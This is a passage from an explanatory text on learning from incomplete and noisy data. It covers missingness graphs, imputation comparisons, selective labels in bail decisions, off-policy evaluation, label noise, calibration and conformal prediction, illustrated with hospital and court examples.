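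Imputation by random draws, EM and weighting all give 26% because they assume that appearance explains the gaps. They would still give 26% if doctors had noticed unrecorded signs and the true rate were 20%. The standard error from multiple imputation would still be about 2 points, because the formula covers chance variation but not a mistaken assumption about why the data are missing.

### Drawing the reasons as a graph

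An analyst has to think about what caused the gaps to decide whether such an assumption is reasonable. Rubin had already urged statisticians to model this process far more often than they did. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, model it with diagrams called missingness graphs. Each column of the data is a point, an arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the second, and each column with gaps has an extra point for whether its value is missing.

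Mohan and Pearl give the example of a school study of age, gender and obesity in which some pupils' weight is missing. If pupils lost their questionnaires by accident, no arrow in the causal graph leads to the point that represents missingness, and the data are missing completely at random. If teenagers rebelled and refused to answer, an arrow leads to that point from age, which the school has on file, and the data are missing at random. If obese pupils were too embarrassed to answer, the arrow comes from obesity. They prove that no method can recover the full joint distribution of age, gender and obesity in this last case, however large the school.

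The graphs also show that a distribution can sometimes be recovered even when data are missing not at random. Suppose older people tend to skip a survey question about income, and richer people tend to skip the one about age. Each gap depends on a value that may itself be missing. But as long as nobody skips a question because of their answer to it, and neither omission affects the other, Mohan and Pearl can recover the joint distribution of age and income by weighting the complete rows.

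In another of their examples, people hide their income because of the income itself, which normally rules out recovery. But the survey also records, for everyone, whether they have enough relevant work experience. Suppose that among those who did report their income, 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners have the experience, and that 45% of all respondents have it. If *h* is the share of high earners, then

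0.8*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*) = 0.45,

so *h* = 0.3, even though many high earners never answered. This works only if experience has no effect on reporting except through income, and if high and low earners differ in experience.

The graph is the weak point because it contains the analyst's assumptions, and a missing arrow can make the answer wrong. But Mohan and Pearl find that data can contradict some graphs, including some that imply data are missing at random. For example, suppose two blood tests both have gaps. If the result of one predicts whether the other is missing, even among patients with the same fully recorded details, then a graph in which only those details affect the gaps must be wrong. This is consistent with Manski's point, which is about a single column with gaps, where there is no second result to check. When neither the graph nor the data are enough, the hospital can, if it is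 willing to pay, find and test a random sample of the untested patients.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*, Grzesiak, Muller and colleagues (2025) compared 73 imputation methods on 24 data sets. They measured how closely the completed table as a whole resembled the original, rather than scoring each filled-in value separately. Chained methods did best, especially those in the mice package.

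A simulation with 5,000 records illustrates the choice of score. About half the values of one column are missing completely at random, and the true slope between the two columns is 1. Filling the gaps with best guesses gave an estimated slope of about 1.5, while random draws gave 1.01 and deleting the incomplete rows gave 1.03. For estimating the slope, deleting those rows was therefore better than filling them in with the predictions that had the smallest errors.

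Grzesiak and colleagues also included tables with naturally occurring gaps, which they believe no general comparison had done before. The true values were unknown, so they used a score that can identify the best method only under a form of the missing-at-random assumption.

Van Buuren's tests of existing software agree with theirs, though he is one of the creators of mice. On his weakly predictable data, mice kept 10.0% of values above the cutoff. missForest, a popular program that fills gaps with best guesses from many decision trees, kept too few, 4.7% to 5.7%. A third program, softImpute, kept too many, about 18%.

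Developers of newer systems still tend to compete on how accurately their systems fill in individual values. TabImpute is a network pretrained to fill gaps in tables, much as TabPFN was pretrained to predict a column. Its developers tested it in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) on 42 small tables with 11 artificial patterns of missing values. A version trained only on values missing completely at random ranked first or second on nine of the patterns. *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction* (2026) later reported that TabOrder was more accurate than TabImpute and all the other methods tested when at least 40% of values were missing. Both results come from the systems' own developers, and they are little help in judging whether a hospital could trust a rate or a correlation calculated from the completed table, because a program can achieve the highest accuracy by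 filling in averages.

*An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) calls the existing benchmarks inadequate and proposes a test of more than 30 methods on over 100 data sets. It also recommends comparisons with programs that learn from incomplete data without filling in the gaps. That comparison is more relevant for many uses of AI, because the user wants a prediction rather than a completed table.

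### Predicting a case without the missing value

Estimating how many patients have a high marker is a different task from predicting whether the next patient has an infection. The program can make that prediction without knowing the missing result, using the probability of infection given what is in the record and the fact that the result is missing.

Suppose the hospital eventually learned which of the 1,000 patients were infected (outcomes that nobody observes are a separate problem). The infection rate was 20% among the 480 tested patients and 2.5% among the 520 untested ones. If nothing else is on file for the next untested patient, the right probability of infection is 0.025, whether or not the marker was missing at random, because the program has learned the infection rate among patients who lack the marker.

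With many tests this becomes impractical, because 20 tests that may each be missing produce over a million patterns of gaps. So most developers fill in the gaps with a simple rule and train an ordinary learner on the result. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that with almost any smooth way of filling in values, including a constant such as the average, a flexible enough learner approaches the best possible prediction from the incomplete records as the training data grow without limit. The result holds for all three of Rubin's cases.

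The proof relies on the patterns that filled-in values create in the data. If the program puts exactly 4.000 in every gap in a column of continuous measurements, almost no genuine reading will equal that number, so the learner can treat it as a code for "missing". More complicated rules also create detectable patterns. When one of three measurements is missing and the program calculates it from the other two, these records lie on a surface in three-dimensional space. The surfaces for different combinations of missing measurements almost never overlap except along their edges or where they cross, so the learner can nearly always tell which values are real.

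The theorem requires inputs that are continuous numbers and a learner that can approach the best prediction for any distribution of data, given enough examples. Future patients must also come from the same population as past ones, with gaps that arise in the same way. The "best possible" prediction is the best that can be made without the missing result, and it may be much worse than a prediction made with it.

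"Without limit" is also a strong condition because the learner may have to learn an awkward rule. Potassium, for example, is dangerous when it is either too low or too high. In a group of untested patients, each patient's level might be equally likely to be 2.5 or 5.5. Filling the gaps with the average gives 4.0, a healthy level, so a rule learned from complete records would declare all of these patients safe when all are in danger. A learner trained on the filled-in records can correct this, but it has to learn that a filled-in 4.0 means danger while measured values just above and below it are fine, so its predictions must jump at 4.0. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that such jumps are generally unavoidable even when each gap is filled with the best possible average, and rules with jumps usually take more data to learn.

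*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) describes a case with a single input and a straight-line relationship. If values are missing completely at random, filling in the average and fitting a straight line is optimal. If the highest values are missing, the right number to fill in is the average of those unobserved values. A more flexible learner can compensate for a wrong fill-in value, but it needs many more observations.

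Later experiments found that more accurate imputation usually improved predictions only slightly. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) tested four ways of filling gaps with three kinds of learner, in about a million training runs on 19 data sets from which 20% or 50% of the values had been deleted completely at random. It measured the accuracy of both the filled-in values and the predictions by R², the share of the variation that an estimate accounts for. Raising the R² of the filled-in values by 0.1 usually raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. With XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees and the best predictor in the study, going from the worst imputation to the best raised imputation R² by about 0.3 and prediction R² by about 0.0075.

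Le Morvan and Varoquaux chose this kind of gap because it is the easiest to fill, so the benefit should be smaller elsewhere. They confirmed this for one pattern in which larger values were more likely to be missing. There, better imputation made XGBoost's predictions slightly worse on average, unless XGBoost also received a *missingness indicator*, an extra column for each input that contains 1 if the value is missing and 0 if it isn't.

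Indicators helped even when values were missing completely at random and the gaps carried no information about the outcome. The benefit disappeared when Le Morvan and Varoquaux shuffled the indicators within each record, so that they still showed how many values were missing but not which ones. They suspect that an indicator works as a switch that makes the jumps easier to learn. In the potassium example, the program could then learn "if the value is missing, predict danger" separately from the rule for measured values.

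These findings are consistent with the comparisons by van Buuren and by Grzesiak and colleagues, in which filling gaps with averages performed poorly. Filling every gap in a column with its average distorts the column's spread and correlations, so it is a bad basis for estimating either. But a learner that only has to predict an outcome can compensate for these distortions.

### When a missing test is itself a clue

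In the hospital's records, the probability of infection is 10.9% across all 1,000 patients but 2.5% for those with no marker result. The missing result reflects the doctors' judgement, because they decided not to order the test. This is called informative missingness, and its effect can be large. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied common laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 86% of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered one was associated with the patient's survival over three years, regardless of the result. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for about two-thirds of the tests where they could compare the two.

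A program that treats a missing marker test as a clue makes better predictions as long as doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. Suppose the laboratory runs out of supplies and no one gets the marker test for a week. Every record then lacks a result, so the program gives every patient a 2.5% probability of infection. That is below the treatment threshold of 10%, so the program withholds treatment from everyone, including the patients doctors would normally have tested, whose infection rate is still 20%.

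The opposite change, in which the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, also causes errors. The program learned what a high marker means mainly from patients who already looked ill, so it will probably overestimate the risk for patients who look well, unless its inputs include how ill a patient looks.

Le Morvan and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that gaps keep arising in the same way. Removing the indicator columns may not help much, since a flexible learner can recognise filled-in values without them. The hospital can at least monitor how often each test is missing and for which patients, and retrain the program when that changes. It can also ask staff to record why they did not order a test, so that "no supplies" and "patient looks well" no longer appear as the same blank.

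## Outcomes that past decisions left unobserved

The hospital could have obtained a missing blood test result by doing the test, but no test can show how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment. Every decision leaves outcomes like this unobserved, because people see only what followed from the action they took.

Statisticians use *potential outcomes* to describe the problem. Each patient has one outcome for each possible action, written here as Y(treat) and Y(withhold), and the record can contain only one of them. In the hospital's loss table, Y(treat) is always 1, while Y(withhold) is 10 for an infected patient and 0 for anyone else. If doctors start treatment before anyone can confirm an infection, and the drug clears any infection, a treated patient's Y(withhold) can never be known.

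Take 1,000 past patients whose records are practically identical. Doctors withheld treatment from 750 of them, and 50 of those turned out to be infected. They treated the other 250. The infection rate among the untreated patients is 50/750, or 6.7%, which is below the treatment threshold of 10%. Two assumptions would let the hospital apply that rate to all 1,000:

- *No unrecorded common cause*: among patients with the same record, the doctors' decision is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This is the missing-at-random assumption applied to outcomes, and unrecorded signs such as a grey complexion can break it in the same way.
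- *Overlap*: in every group of patients, doctors had some chance of choosing each action. If they treated every newborn, the hospital has no untreated newborns to learn from.

The notation also assumes that one patient's outcome doesn't depend on another patient's treatment, which is doubtful for an infection that spreads around a ward.

The hospital can check overlap by counting, but it can't check the first assumption from its records. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 250 treated patients may have been infected, so the worst-case bounds on the overall rate are 5% (50/1,000) and 30% (300/1,000).

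### Judges and bail

The best-studied example comes from American courts, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls this selective labelling, because the outcome that a program should learn to predict is observed only when a human has made a particular decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses this as learning P(Y | X, released) instead of P(Y | X). If two men have the same record and the judge jails the one who makes threats in the courtroom, a program trained on released defendants learns only from the other.

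*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. A program trained on these labels could learn that the defendants judges trusted least were the most likely to appear in court. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling detained defendants: keeping the labels, counting every detention as a failure to appear, dropping the cases, dropping them and reweighting the rest, and copying outcomes from similar released defendants. They tested each method with three types of model, and on defendants with known outcomes all 15 combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Yet the predicted risks differed considerably between methods, sometimes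 more than between types of model. Determining which method is right would require knowing whether the detained defendants would have appeared if released, which was never observed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around this, called *contraction*, that uses differences between judges. Where a court assigns cases more or less at random, every judge sees similar defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, and 18 fail to appear. A strict judge releases 70 out of 100, and 10 fail to appear. To compare a program with the strict judge, researchers have the program pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail. The other 70 were actually released, so the court knows whether each of them appeared. If 7 failed to appear, the program did better than the strict judge at the same release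 rate. The method works even if the judges act on information that nobody recorded.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied more than 700,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model made of many decision trees on the released defendants, using the charge, the criminal record and age. They then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the share in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. They found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. (In the main analysis, "crime" meant failing to appear, because New York law told judges to consider only that risk.)

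Contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, so the 41.9% figure can't rest on it alone. Jailing far fewer people means releasing some whom judges jailed, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how those people would have behaved. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably use information that the data don't capture. If judges use it well, jailed defendants are riskier than their records suggest, and the gains are smaller. Kleinberg and colleagues allowed for this in several ways and still found potentially large gains.

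They also recognised that judges may have other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. A program that does better than judges at reducing missed court dates may do worse on those aims. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge also sets the amount of bail, rather than simply choosing between release and jail, so whether a defendant goes home can depend on money.

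### What differences between judges can establish

The lenient judge released 20 more people and had 8 more failures, but the resulting ratio of 40% isn't the failure rate for all defendants, including those whom both judges would jail. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that a ratio of this kind equals the overall failure rate only if the effect of being assigned to one judge instead of another is unrelated to a defendant's risk. That can't be true here, because if 40 of every 100 defendants would fail to appear, and 18 did so among the lenient judge's 90, the other 22 would have to come from the 10 people in jail. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong and derive bounds instead. In this example, the overall failure rate is between 18%, if none of those 10 would have failed to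 appear, and 28%, if all of them would have.

The 40% could still be the failure rate of the extra 20 people, but only if the strict judge jails everyone the lenient judge would jail. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example where a similar assumption fails. One judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge rules against more defendants overall (59% compared with 51%) but is much less likely to find a careful person liable.

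*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* avoids this assumption by using the variation between real judges to estimate what would happen under a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. In the example, 14.3% of the defendants released by the strict judge failed to appear, compared with 20% of those released by the lenient judge. A straight line through those two points reaches about 23% at a release rate of 100%. This estimate is reasonable if the failure-to-appear rate rises linearly with the release rate, but data from two judges can't show whether it does.

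A randomised trial of advice to judges provides better evidence. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares judges' decisions with and without an AI's recommendation. Suppose 2,000 cases are split at random, so that 1,000 come with a recommendation and 1,000 don't. Without it, judges release 700 people, and 600 of them appear in court while 100 don't. With it, they release 720, and 630 appear while 90 don't, which is 10 fewer failures to appear. Nobody can see how many people the judges jailed needlessly, but because the groups are alike, about the same number *N* in each would appear if released. The needless detentions are therefore *N* − 600 without the recommendation and *N* − 630 with it, so the recommendation prevented about 30 of them, whatever *N* is.

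This subtraction doesn't work for an AI deciding alone, because it would release some people whom every judge would jail. D'Amour shows that the result is then a range, which widens as the number of such people grows. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' data, a risk score didn't make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and the score alone did worse than the judges. These results are less encouraging than the New York simulation, although the score was much simpler than Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

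### Predicting the wrong outcome

Outcome data can be complete and still mislead if it records the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a well-known case, an algorithm that American health systems widely used to choose patients for extra care. According to Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, the algorithm used past health care costs as a proxy for need. On average, more money is spent on white patients than on equally ill Black patients, so white patients got higher scores and more help.

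Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $8,000 of care a year and the other, who lives far from a clinic, receives $5,000. A program that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher. Ten times as many billing records would only reinforce that ranking. Predicting the number of chronic illnesses would be closer to what the hospital wants, but would still miss illnesses that no doctor had diagnosed.

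*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that developers should give a risk model all the available data. If police patrol one neighbourhood heavily, a defendant's address may help predict arrests but be of little use in predicting crime. Adding the address to the model then improves predictions of arrests, the recorded outcome, but can worsen predictions of crime, the outcome that matters. Decisions based on those predictions can also distort later records. MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux* describes predictive policing systems that send officers to an area, where the extra scrutiny produces more crime reports, which lead the system to send more officers.

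### Estimating the loss from a rule nobody has used

The hospital knows that its doctors' own decisions for the 1,000 similar patients had an average cost of (50 × 10 + 250 × 1)/1,000 = 0.75 per patient. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records of decisions made under the old rule to estimate what a different rule would have cost.

Let π(a | x) be the probability that the new rule takes action a for a patient with record x, and b(a | x) the probability that the doctors took it. If ℓᵢ is the loss recorded for patient i, the inverse-propensity estimate is

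(1/n) × Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × ℓᵢ.

This applies the weighting method for missing values to actions. Suppose the new rule withholds treatment from everyone with this record. The treated patients then get a weight of 0, because the new rule would not have treated them. The doctors withheld treatment 75% of the time, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 1/0.75. The estimate is (50 × 10/0.75)/1,000 = 0.67, compared with 1 for treating everyone.

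Rarely taken actions cause the same instability as rarely ordered tests. The table is for 1,000 hypothetical patients with a true infection rate of 1 in 15, so the right answer is always 0.67.

| How often doctors withheld treatment | Untreated patients expected | Weight of each | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 750 | 1.33 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 2% | 20 | 50 | 0.58 |
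| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | 2.58 |

In the bottom row, the estimate is usually 0 and very occasionally 10 or more. Sequences of decisions make this worse because the weights multiply. If a new rule makes ten choices in a row, and the old one made the same choice half the time at each step, only about one patient history in 1,024 matches, and that history gets a weight of 1,024. Analysts often cap the weights, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate.

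The *doubly robust* estimate adds a model m(x, a) that predicts the loss from each action:

(1/n) × Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a) + [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / b(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × (ℓᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }.

The first part is the model's prediction for the new rule. The second corrects that prediction using the model's errors on patients for whom the doctors did what the new rule would do. Suppose the model predicts an average loss of 0.4 without treatment, which is too low. Its errors on the 750 untreated patients add up to 50 × 9.6 − 700 × 0.4 = 200. Dividing this sum by 0.75 and then by 1,000 gives a correction of 0.27, which brings the estimate to 0.67.

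Now suppose the model is right, but the hospital wrongly believes that doctors withheld treatment only half the time. Inverse-propensity weighting then gives 1.0, which would make the new rule look no better than treating everyone. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.67, because the model's errors add up to zero and still do when multiplied by the wrong weight. So with enough data, the doubly robust estimate is accurate as long as either the model or the probabilities are right.

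The doubly robust estimate reduces variance only as far as the model can predict individual outcomes. If these patients' records don't distinguish them, the best possible model predicts 0.67 for each, and the standard error in the 2% row only falls from 0.58 to about 0.56. The formula also doesn't protect against an unrecorded common cause. If all 250 treated patients were infected, withholding treatment from everyone would have led to a loss of 3 per patient, and both methods would still give 0.67.

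### Pretrained models for causal estimates

Researchers have recently begun to pretrain networks to estimate treatment effects, much as the TabPFN team did for prediction. A simulator can calculate both potential outcomes for every artificial patient, which is impossible for a real one. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) trains networks on such simulated data, so that they can estimate the effect of a treatment in a new table without further training. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, contrast this with the traditional procedure, in which an analyst proposes a causal mechanism, selects an estimator and trains it afresh for each problem.

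This saves a lot of work, but the result still depends on the analyst's assumptions, which are now built into the simulator. If every simulated table includes all the common causes, the network will treat a real table as if it does too, and estimate the infection rate of the 1,000 patients at about 6.7%. If the simulator sometimes leaves common causes out, a well-trained network should give a wider range. That range will depend on how strong the designers made the hidden causes, and more records from the same doctors won't remove the uncertainty.

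*Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) considers a more modest use, in which TabPFN supplies the predictions of treatments and outcomes that a conventional causal estimate requires. The paper treats it as an open question whether TabPFN's accuracy carries over to the causal estimate. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a model that predicts the doctors' decisions very accurately will put many of the probabilities in b close to 0 or 1, and probabilities near 0 make the weights extremely large.

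### Randomising on purpose

The hospital can obtain the missing outcomes by assigning treatment at random. Randomisation guarantees overlap and, apart from accidental imbalances, rules out unrecorded common causes, because a coin toss doesn't depend on a patient's complexion. It also means the hospital knows b exactly.

The gain from exploring can be large when a cautious rule's mistake would otherwise never be discovered. IBM Research (2021) describes this problem for accept-or-reject decisions such as lending. An accepted applicant who succeeds brings in 1 − *c*, one who fails brings in −*c*, and a rejected applicant brings in 0 and no information. Suppose *c* is 0.55 and a lender thinks a new group of borrowers is equally likely to have a repayment rate of 80% or 20%. A loan then loses 0.05 on average, so a lender who considers only the next loan rejects the whole group forever. Ten trial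 loans would lose 0.5 on average and would almost always reveal the true rate. If it is 80%, every later loan earns 0.25 on average. IBM Research therefore proposes maximising the total reward over time, with later rewards counting somewhat less, so that the calculation includes the cost of exploring.

When decisions concern patients or defendants, other people bear the losses from randomising. Treating a patient has an expected loss of 1, while withholding treatment has an expected loss of 1.2 if the chance of infection is 12% and 3 if it is 30%. A hospital could randomise only patients near the threshold, where the expected harm is small, but it would then learn little about anyone else. Medical ethics generally allows a randomised trial only when experts are uncertain which treatment is better and patients consent. A court probably couldn't meet those conditions, because jailing people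 at random would take away their liberty to improve a data set, and releasing people at random would put others at risk without their consent. Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial avoided much of this difficulty by randomising the recommendation and leaving every decision to a judge.

### Deciding when the probability is only a range

Suppose the hospital has run no trial, and at night a program must decide without human help whether to treat new patients like the 1,000. Without further assumptions, the program can only narrow their infection risk *p* to between 0.05 and 0.30. The treatment threshold of 0.1 falls inside that range, so the usual rule doesn't determine whether to treat them.

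One approach is to minimise the largest possible *regret*, which is a decision's expected loss minus that of the best decision for the true *p*. If *p* is 0.05, withholding has an expected loss of 0.5 and treating has an expected loss of 1, so treating has a regret of 0.5. If *p* is 0.30, withholding has an expected loss of 3, so its regret is 2. The program can also treat a random share *q* of patients. The regret is then 0.5*q* if *p* is 0.05 and 2(1 − *q*) if *p* is 0.30, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 0.8.

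| Rule | Regret if *p* = 0.05 | Regret if *p* = 0.30 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Treat a random 80% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The alternative is to put a prior on *p* and minimise the average loss. Only the average of *p* matters, because the loss from withholding is linear in *p*. If every value from 0.05 to 0.30 is equally likely, the average is 0.175, withholding has an expected loss of 1.75, and the program should treat everyone. Treating a random 80% would have an expected loss of 1.15 per patient, 0.15 more than treating everyone.

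Averaging relies on a prior that the records can't correct. A doctor who thinks unrecorded signs hardly mattered may put *p* at 0.07 and withhold treatment, while a colleague puts it at 0.2 and treats. More records won't bring their estimates together, as they would have for the two doctors who disagreed about a new type of patient, because this disagreement is about people whose outcomes nobody saw.

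Minimax regret needs no prior, but the policy it recommends depends on the least believable cases. The 80% figure comes from assuming either that none of the 250 patients whom doctors chose to treat were infected (*p* = 0.05) or that all of them were (*p* = 0.30), and hardly anyone would believe either. Adding an option that nobody ends up choosing can also change which of the other options has the smallest maximum regret, which many decision theorists consider irrational. The rule leaves one in five patients untreated at random, which would be difficult to explain to the family of someone who died.

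Manski has defended splitting treatment this way, partly because the split also works as an experiment. After 500 patients, the hospital would have about 100 who had been randomly left untreated. If 12 of them were infected, the estimate of *p* would be 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.03. That would practically rule out 0.30, though the hospital still couldn't be sure whether *p* was above or below the threshold.

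## Noise, uncertainty estimates and the choice to act, defer or abstain

Even a hospital with no gaps in its records would get some predictions wrong because of noise. A short formula separates this error from the kind that more data would remove. Suppose a share *p* of the patients with a certain record are infected, and the program's estimate is *q*. Count an infection as 1 and no infection as 0, and square the difference between the result and *q*. The average is

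*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible error. If *p* is 0.3, this error is 0.21 even for a program that knows *p* exactly. The second term is the reducible error, and an estimate of 0.2 adds 0.01. If the program uses the infection rate among *n* earlier patients with the same record, the reducible error averages *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is 0.01 for 21 patients and 0.0001 for 2,100. Researchers often call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

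"Irreducible" here means irreducible with these inputs. More data won't remove all of the reducible error if the program is too simple. For example, a program that has to give the same estimate to two equally large wards with infection rates of 5% and 15% will estimate 10% and be five percentage points off for both.

### When the recorded answers are wrong

The formula assumes that the hospital's records of who was infected are correct. Suppose instead that a faulty system flips each recorded result (the label) with probability 0.2, whatever the patient. A rule with a true error rate *R* then disagrees with the recorded label with probability

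0.8 × *R* + 0.2 × (1 − *R*) = 0.2 + 0.6*R*.

When 20% of labels are flipped at random, a rule that is wrong about 5% of patients disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong about 15% disagrees with 29%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that this holds for any two rules and any flipping rate below one half. But the gap between the rules shrinks from ten percentage points to six. Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of records, so detecting a gap 0.6 times as wide takes about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many records. For a flipping rate η, the factor is 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

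*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves, for one simple kind of classification problem, that no method can improve on this dependence on the noise rate. It also shows that, with enough examples, the trained classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

The rule with the fewest errors stays the same, but the probabilities change. Patients with a true infection rate *p* appear in the hospital's records with a rate of 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is never below 0.2, so the hospital would treat everyone if it kept its usual threshold of 0.1. The right threshold for these records is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, but the hospital can calculate it only if it knows the flipping rate. Diochnos explains that if some available rule is perfect, the rate at which it disagrees with the labels equals the flipping rate. The hospital has no such rule, so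 it would have to estimate the rate by repeating the tests for a sample of patients.

Now suppose the laboratory misses 30% of infections and never reports one that isn't there. The recorded rate is 0.7*p*, so a threshold of 0.1 acts like a true threshold of 0.143, and patients whose true risk is between 0.1 and 0.143 go untreated. Collecting more records doesn't correct this. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the general relation, in which the recorded probability is a linear function of the true one. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the patient is infected, the records still rank patients correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on classifying particles, says the only difficulty is then finding the right threshold, which here is 0.07.

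The ranking itself fails when the errors depend on something else in the record. Suppose the laboratory misses 30% of infections on ward A and none on ward B. The program then estimates a risk of 9.1% for patients on A whose true risk is 13%, and correctly estimates 11% for patients on B whose true risk is 11%. It treats the patients on B but not the higher-risk patients on A. No single threshold corrects this, and nothing in the records shows that it has happened.

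Deliberate tampering is a worse case. Diochnos presents a theorem by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that no learner can guarantee an error below 5% if a tamperer controls about 4.8% of the examples (0.05/1.05) and can alter inputs as well as labels. The proof uses two rules that disagree only about one type of patient, which makes up 5% of admissions. The tamperer adds fake patients of that type with the wrong label until right and wrong labels are equally common, so the data look the same whichever rule is true.

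### Checking stated probabilities

The hospital's decision depends on whether *p* is above 0.1, so the program has to get the probabilities right as well as rank patients well. A program is calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.2 turn out to be infected, and likewise for every other value. To measure this, the hospital takes patients who weren't in the program's training data, groups them by predicted probability, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who were infected.

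| Stated probability | Patients | Infected | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 72 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The usual summary, the *expected calibration error*, averages the gaps weighted by the number of patients:

0.6 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.052.

This number doesn't show whether the errors change treatment decisions, which matters most to the hospital. The gap of 0.10 in the bottom row changes no decision, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both far above the threshold. The smaller gap in the top row leaves 600 patients untreated at an expected loss of 1.2 each, compared with an expected loss of 1 if they were treated. The hospital can correct for this gap by reading every 0.05 from this program as 0.12, as long as the pattern continues. A program can also be perfectly calibrated without being informative.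 If it gives every patient the overall rate of 0.182, it can't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

An *ensemble* helps to show how much of the uncertainty is reducible. The hospital trains several networks from different random starting points, or on different samples of its records, and compares their predictions. Suppose five networks give one patient probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45, and all five give another patient 0.15. The average is 0.15 for each patient, so the hospital should treat both. But the training data were not enough to make the networks agree about the first patient, and more data on similar cases or a further test might change the decision. For this patient, the variance of the outcome, 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, is the sum of the average variance that the networks predict (0.1007) and the variance between their probabilities (0.0268). Disagreement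 therefore accounts for about a fifth of this patient's uncertainty.

Agreement among the five networks is weaker evidence because they all learned from the same records. If the laboratory missed infections on ward A, they will all produce the same underestimate.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s on, puts a guaranteed range around the output of any model, even an inaccurate one. Suppose the hospital wants a range for how many days a patient will stay and accepts being wrong 10% of the time.

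1. Train the model as usual, but set aside 99 patients whose stays are known.
2. For each of these calibration patients, calculate a score, here the number of days by which the prediction was wrong.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (In general, it is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for *n* patients and a target error of α.)
4. For a new patient, give the prediction plus or minus the cut-off. If the cut-off is 3.2 days and the prediction is 6, the range is 2.8 to 9.2 days.

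The reason for taking the 90th score is a counting argument. The new patient's score and the 99 others make 100 scores, and if nothing distinguishes the new patient in advance, that score is equally likely to be in any position from smallest to largest. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and in exactly those cases the range contains the true stay (ignoring ties). In symbols,

P(true value is in the range) ≥ 1 − α.

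The argument requires the 100 patients to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. It makes no assumption about the model or about how stays are distributed. A poor model has larger errors on the calibration patients, so its ranges are wider.

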